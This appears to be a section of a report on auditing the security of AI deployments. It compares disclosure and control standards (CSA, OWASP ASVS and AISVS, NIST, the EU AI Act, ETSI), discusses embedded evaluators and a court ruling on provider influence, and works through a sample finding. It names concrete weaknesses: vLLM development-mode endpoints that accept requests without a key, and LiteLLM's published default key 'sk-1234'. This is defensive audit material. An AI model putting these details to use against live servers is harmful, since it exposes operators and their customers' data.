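The Cloud Security Alliance comes closest to a disclosure rule that an auditor can test. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* covers platforms that pass data to *sub-processors*, other companies that handle it on the platform's behalf. Auditors look for a register of each sub-processor's name, location, purpose, data access and data protections. They then sample transfers to check that the platform disclosed the sub-processor before sending it data. The platform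 must also pass on disclosures from its own model and cloud providers, which would help a buyer who doesn't know what is inside a finished product. But the rule covers personal and sensitive data that other companies handle, so it would not reach a maintenance account that the platform's own engineers use.

### Two standards that point to each other

Version 4 of OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), an older standard for ordinary web software, clearly requires companies to disable debug modes in production (OWASP, *Annotated Application Security Verification Standard*).

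OWASP's preface to the AISVS draft says that the AI standard doesn't repeat requirements that ASVS covers, and that organisations should apply both. ASVS leaves AI out. SoftwareMill's *What's New in ASVS 5.0* reports that this was deliberate, because the people behind ASVS thought AI was "worth a separate standard".

This is a sensible division of labour for a company that uses both. But if the insurer hires someone to audit "the AI system" and they agree to use only AISVS, the auditor could spend weeks on prompt filters and training data and never check whether the server is in debug mode. SRLabs got into the unnamed organisation's assistant through this sort of ordinary web fault.

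### Laws and management standards

Other well-known AI frameworks are mostly less technical. OWASP treats the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and EU AI Act compliance guides as covering governance, and offers AISVS as a source of technical checks to use alongside them. A company could have a well-run ISO/IEC 42001 management system, with named owners and regular reviews, and still miss a gateway that nobody had listed for review.

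NIST's control overlays for AI are more technical. They adapt the agency's general security catalogue, which already includes an instruction to change default passwords before first use. That instruction applies to any system with a password, so it would cover the insurer's gateway.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter them by exploiting their weaknesses. A default administrator key would make that very hard, but the article doesn't mention default keys or set a test for them. The security measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models are mainly for makers of the most capable models and concentrate on preventing theft of unreleased weights.

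The Cloud Security Alliance has mapped its controls to the Act and to NIST's framework. The mapping should help an auditor find the control that corresponds to a legal duty, but a company that meets the control has not necessarily met the duty.

### What outside auditors can see at a hosted service

*The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the AISVS draft, estimates that most teams using someone else's model through an API control "maybe 10%" of what the standard describes, but gives no basis for the figure. More usefully, it suggests that the standard should separate what customers must do from what providers must do, and that customers should ask providers for evidence that they have met their requirements. If a provider has none, the customer has to decide whether to accept the risk.

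The evidence is usually another auditor's report. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) has auditors obtain reports such as SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 where they exist. They then check that the earlier audit covered the provider's training environments, data pipelines and live servers, and that the provider fixed what it found. The coverage check is the important one, because Paradox.ai had completed both kinds of audit and this gave McDonald's no information about the test account.

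A few evaluators now have much closer access to the systems. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access much like an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

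OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

A customer shouldn't count either arrangement as evidence about access controls until an assessor publishes something about them. The four organisations are known mainly for studying how models behave and what goes on inside them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, estimated how fast the company's models are improving and how much of the speed-up comes from AI, which has little to do with maintenance accounts. Someone with employee-like access could probably find out who can read customers' conversations or change a live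 model, but might never have a reason to ask. At OpenAI, whether anyone checks this depends on each assessor's scope.

The published version of METR's assessment omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic withheld, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR saw that evidence, so its estimate deserves more trust than an outsider's guess, but readers cannot repeat the work, which is the usual test of audit evidence. If METR reported on maintenance access, Anthropic would have a better reason to redact the details, and the insurer would have to trust METR's judgement.

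### The Anthropic rulings

One US court has accepted that a provider's influence over its own model can be a security risk to the customer. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported.

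Anthropic had won a related case in August, when a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The two courts were answering slightly different questions. Retaliation is about why the government acted, and a government can act for a bad reason against a company that does pose a risk. The appeals majority accepted an argument about what Anthropic could do.

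That argument applies even if the provider has no secret account, because a company that trains a model and writes its updates can influence it openly, and every customer knows this. The appeals ruling therefore supports asking customers to assess a provider's continuing control, but it is poor support for a finding of *undisclosed* access. The insurer also has less reason than an army to fear that its supplier will object to how it uses the model.

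The insurer can reasonably ask for warning before the model changes. ETSI requires developers to notify operators of security updates, but only recommends that they help operators evaluate changes to a model, for instance by giving them early access or keeping numbered versions of the API. The insurer might therefore do better to put advance warning in the contract than to wait for an auditor to find a rule that requires it.

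### Do existing categories already fit?

An auditor could have reported two of the earlier incidents under existing names. The research organisation RAND lists security controls for AI systems and the threats each one addresses. For the control that restricts a model's interface to authorised users, three of the threats come from OWASP's 2023 list for conventional APIs, and two of those match the incidents almost exactly. McHire's unprotected applicant records were a case of "broken object level authorization", and LiteLLM's test endpoints, which ordinary users could call, were a case of "broken function level authorization".

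RAND's list also includes threats specific to AI, such as stealing a model by querying it. It uses new names only for new kinds of attack, which seems right.

The same argument covers hard-coded passwords, default passwords and active debug code, all of which have CWE numbers. It works less well for the question of who knew about the flaw. MITRE explains that debug entry points are risky partly because nobody considered them during design or testing, but vLLM's maintainers did consider theirs and published a warning. An auditor who writes only "CWE-489" does not record whether the vendor warned its customers, which the insurer would want to know before renewing the contract.

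The auditor could also keep that information without a new category, by using the existing CWE number and adding a line to the finding to record who had been told about the access, where and when. An audit firm could add such a line to its template without asking any standards body.

### Does AI access reach further?

Shriki is right that a gateway administrator can do far more than run up a bill, but a database administrator at the insurer can also read every claim. Auditors already account for this by rating a fault in the database's login as more severe than the same fault in the canteen's booking system. Wide access is a better reason to rate a finding "high" than to put it in a separate category.

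It is still a good reason to add tests. Someone who edits a system prompt or replaces a model's weights can change every answer without touching the application's code, so an auditor who samples only code changes would miss the change.

ETSI recommends, but does not require, that developers keep a log of changes to system prompts, and says they can share it with operators and users. A compulsory log would have given an auditor a record to check after the unauthorised change to Grok, unless whoever bypassed xAI's review could also bypass the log.

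### Would a new label produce noise?

OWASP's catalogue of weaknesses in mobile apps shows the risk of adding categories. The mobile security company NowSecure reports that the draft catalogue had 119 entries, of which 89 were still placeholders. Different contributors had written the other 30 over two years, with no shared structure. OWASP later cut the list to 78, partly by merging near-duplicates, such as nine entries about unsafe handling of data, one for each possible source of the data.

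An "undisclosed developer access" category could also easily lead auditors to report one flaw several times. One vLLM server in development mode might appear in an audit report as active debug code, as missing authentication and as undisclosed access. A manager who counts findings would see three problems, although changing one setting would fix them all.

But the mobile catalogue also shows how to fix this. Each entry now has a permanent number and the same four parts: what the weakness is, how it arises, how it could harm the business and how to fix it. Every test in OWASP's mobile testing guide now links to a specific weakness. The problems came from overlapping, incomplete entries, so a carefully defined new entry need not repeat them.

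"Undisclosed" is the hard word to define in "undisclosed developer access". A usable definition would have to specify which documents count as disclosure, perhaps only those the vendor gave the buyer, and whether telling one engineer is enough.

The test can be much clearer than many others in AI security. *The First Real Standard for AI Security* criticizes AISVS for requiring companies to screen inputs for malicious instructions without specifying how many the screen should catch. Testing a published key requires no such threshold, because the gateway either accepts the key or refuses it.

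### Would disclosure help attackers?

A provider might reasonably object that publishing a list of its maintenance accounts would help intruders choose a target. But the insurer only needs to know whether the provider's staff can read the insurer's conversations, in what circumstances, and who has to approve it. The provider could show the accounts to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

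The Siemens and Juniper passwords both became public, so a vendor can't safely assume that its own will stay secret.

The objection is even weaker for open-source software. An attacker can read vLLM's code and find the endpoints that don't check the key. The operator is less likely to do so, and gains more from a published list. LiteLLM's public setup guide did help attackers, because it included a working key, `sk-1234`. LiteLLM could have told operators, as it does now, that the gateway has an all-powerful administrator account without giving everyone the same password.

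If an auditor finds a hard-coded password that customers can't disable themselves, publishing it before the vendor has a fix exposes every other customer. ETSI requires developers and operators to publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports, so the auditor should at least be able to find out whom to tell first.

### A sample finding: the server left in development mode

Suppose the insurer has adopted vLLM's instruction never to enable development mode in production. An auditor then examines the server that summarises customers' letters. The insurer, the dates and the numbers below are invented, but the software behaves as vLLM's documentation describes.

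| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Development mode active on the claims-summary server |
| Category | Active debug code (CWE-489) |
| Rule | The insurer's AI server policy forbids vLLM's development mode on any server that handles customers' data. |
| Observed condition | On 12 November 2026 the server answered a request to `/is_sleeping` that carried no key. An administrator showed the auditor that `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE` was set to 1. |
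| How to repeat the test | From a computer on the claims office network, send the request straight to the server without a key. Then send it through the reverse proxy. On 12 November the server answered and the proxy refused. |
| Limits of the test | The auditor did not call `/collective_rpc`, because doing so could have disrupted the service. The description of its effect relies on vLLM's documentation. |
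| Disclosure | vLLM's public security page describes the mode. The platform team had read the page, but the security team did not know the mode was on. |
| Cause | An engineer turned the mode on in August to investigate slow replies. The change request had no end date, and the release checklist does not cover the setting. |
| Effect | Anyone on the office network can read the server's detailed configuration and call internal functions of the engine that runs the model. |
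| Severity | High. About 600 computers can reach the server directly, but the internet cannot. |
| Recommendation | Turn the mode off and restart the server. Accept connections only from the proxy. Search the logs since August for requests to development endpoints. Add the setting to the checklist. |
| Owner and deadline | Head of the AI platform team. One working day to turn the mode off, 30 days for the rest. |
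| Retest | Repeat both requests. Neither should return the engine's status. |

The recommendation to accept connections only from the proxy is included because `/pause` and `/update_weights` would still accept requests without a key after development mode was turned off. An auditor who retested only `/is_sleeping` could close the finding while anyone in the office could still stop the service.

The entry on limits keeps the auditor from overstating what the test proved. The request to `/is_sleeping` shows that the mode is on and that the server doesn't require a key, but not whether anyone has misused the server. The log search may not settle that either if the logs go back only a month.

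The auditor should also ask whether anyone approved an exception to the policy. Under the Cloud Security Alliance guidelines, auditors look for a written reason, an approver and an expiry or renewal date. If the insurer had all three, the auditor might reduce the finding to a remark about whether the reason was good enough.

If a vendor had instead supplied the server inside a finished product, with the mode on and undocumented in the manual, the test, the category and most of the effect would stay the same. The auditor would change the entries on disclosure and cause, and would have to name as owner whoever manages that vendor at the insurer. A reader comparing the two findings could immediately see what the vendor had failed to disclose.

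### The same form for a provider's maintenance access

Now suppose the insurer uses a hosted model, and the auditor wants to report that the provider's engineers can read customers' letters while fixing faults.

The first difficulty is finding a rule that undisclosed developer access breaks. The contract may not cover maintenance. The closest requirement is ETSI's, which is to explain how data is accessed, and the provider may already have met it with its sentence about authorised staff.

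The observed condition is worse because the auditor can't log in to the provider's servers or ask for a list of accounts, and has only the provider's answers to a questionnaire. A second auditor could send the same questions and get the same answers, but this would only confirm what the provider says about itself. The provider can be mistaken without lying, as Juniper would have been.

Without an observation, the auditor can only guess at the later entries. The provider might have two engineers who need a manager's approval for each session and leave a record every time. Or it might have given standing access to hundreds of people at outside contractors, the kind of access that apparently let outsiders use Mythos Preview. The first arrangement might deserve no finding and the second a severe one. The auditor also cannot identify a cause to record, and nobody at the insurer can carry out a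 recommendation to close the access path.

The form becomes usable again if the auditor reports on the insurer's own records. Suppose the insurer's purchasing policy requires evidence of who can access customers' data at each supplier. The auditor opens the file on the model provider and finds a SOC 2 report that doesn't cover support staff. Any other auditor can check the same file. The cause might be that the purchasing checklist requires a certificate but doesn't require anyone to check what it covers. The effect is that the insurer can't tell its customers who can read their letters.

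The insurer can ask the provider for a report that covers support staff, or for a record of each time someone opened the insurer's data. It can require either one in the next contract, and until then remove names and policy numbers from letters before they leave its network. If the provider had an embedded assessor whose scope included maintenance accounts, that assessor could fill in the missing entries and publish at least the conclusion.

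The auditor should title the finding "No evidence of who can access customers' data at the model provider", which is accurate even if that access turns out to be well controlled. With the title "Undisclosed provider access", the auditor would be accusing the provider of something the auditor never saw.
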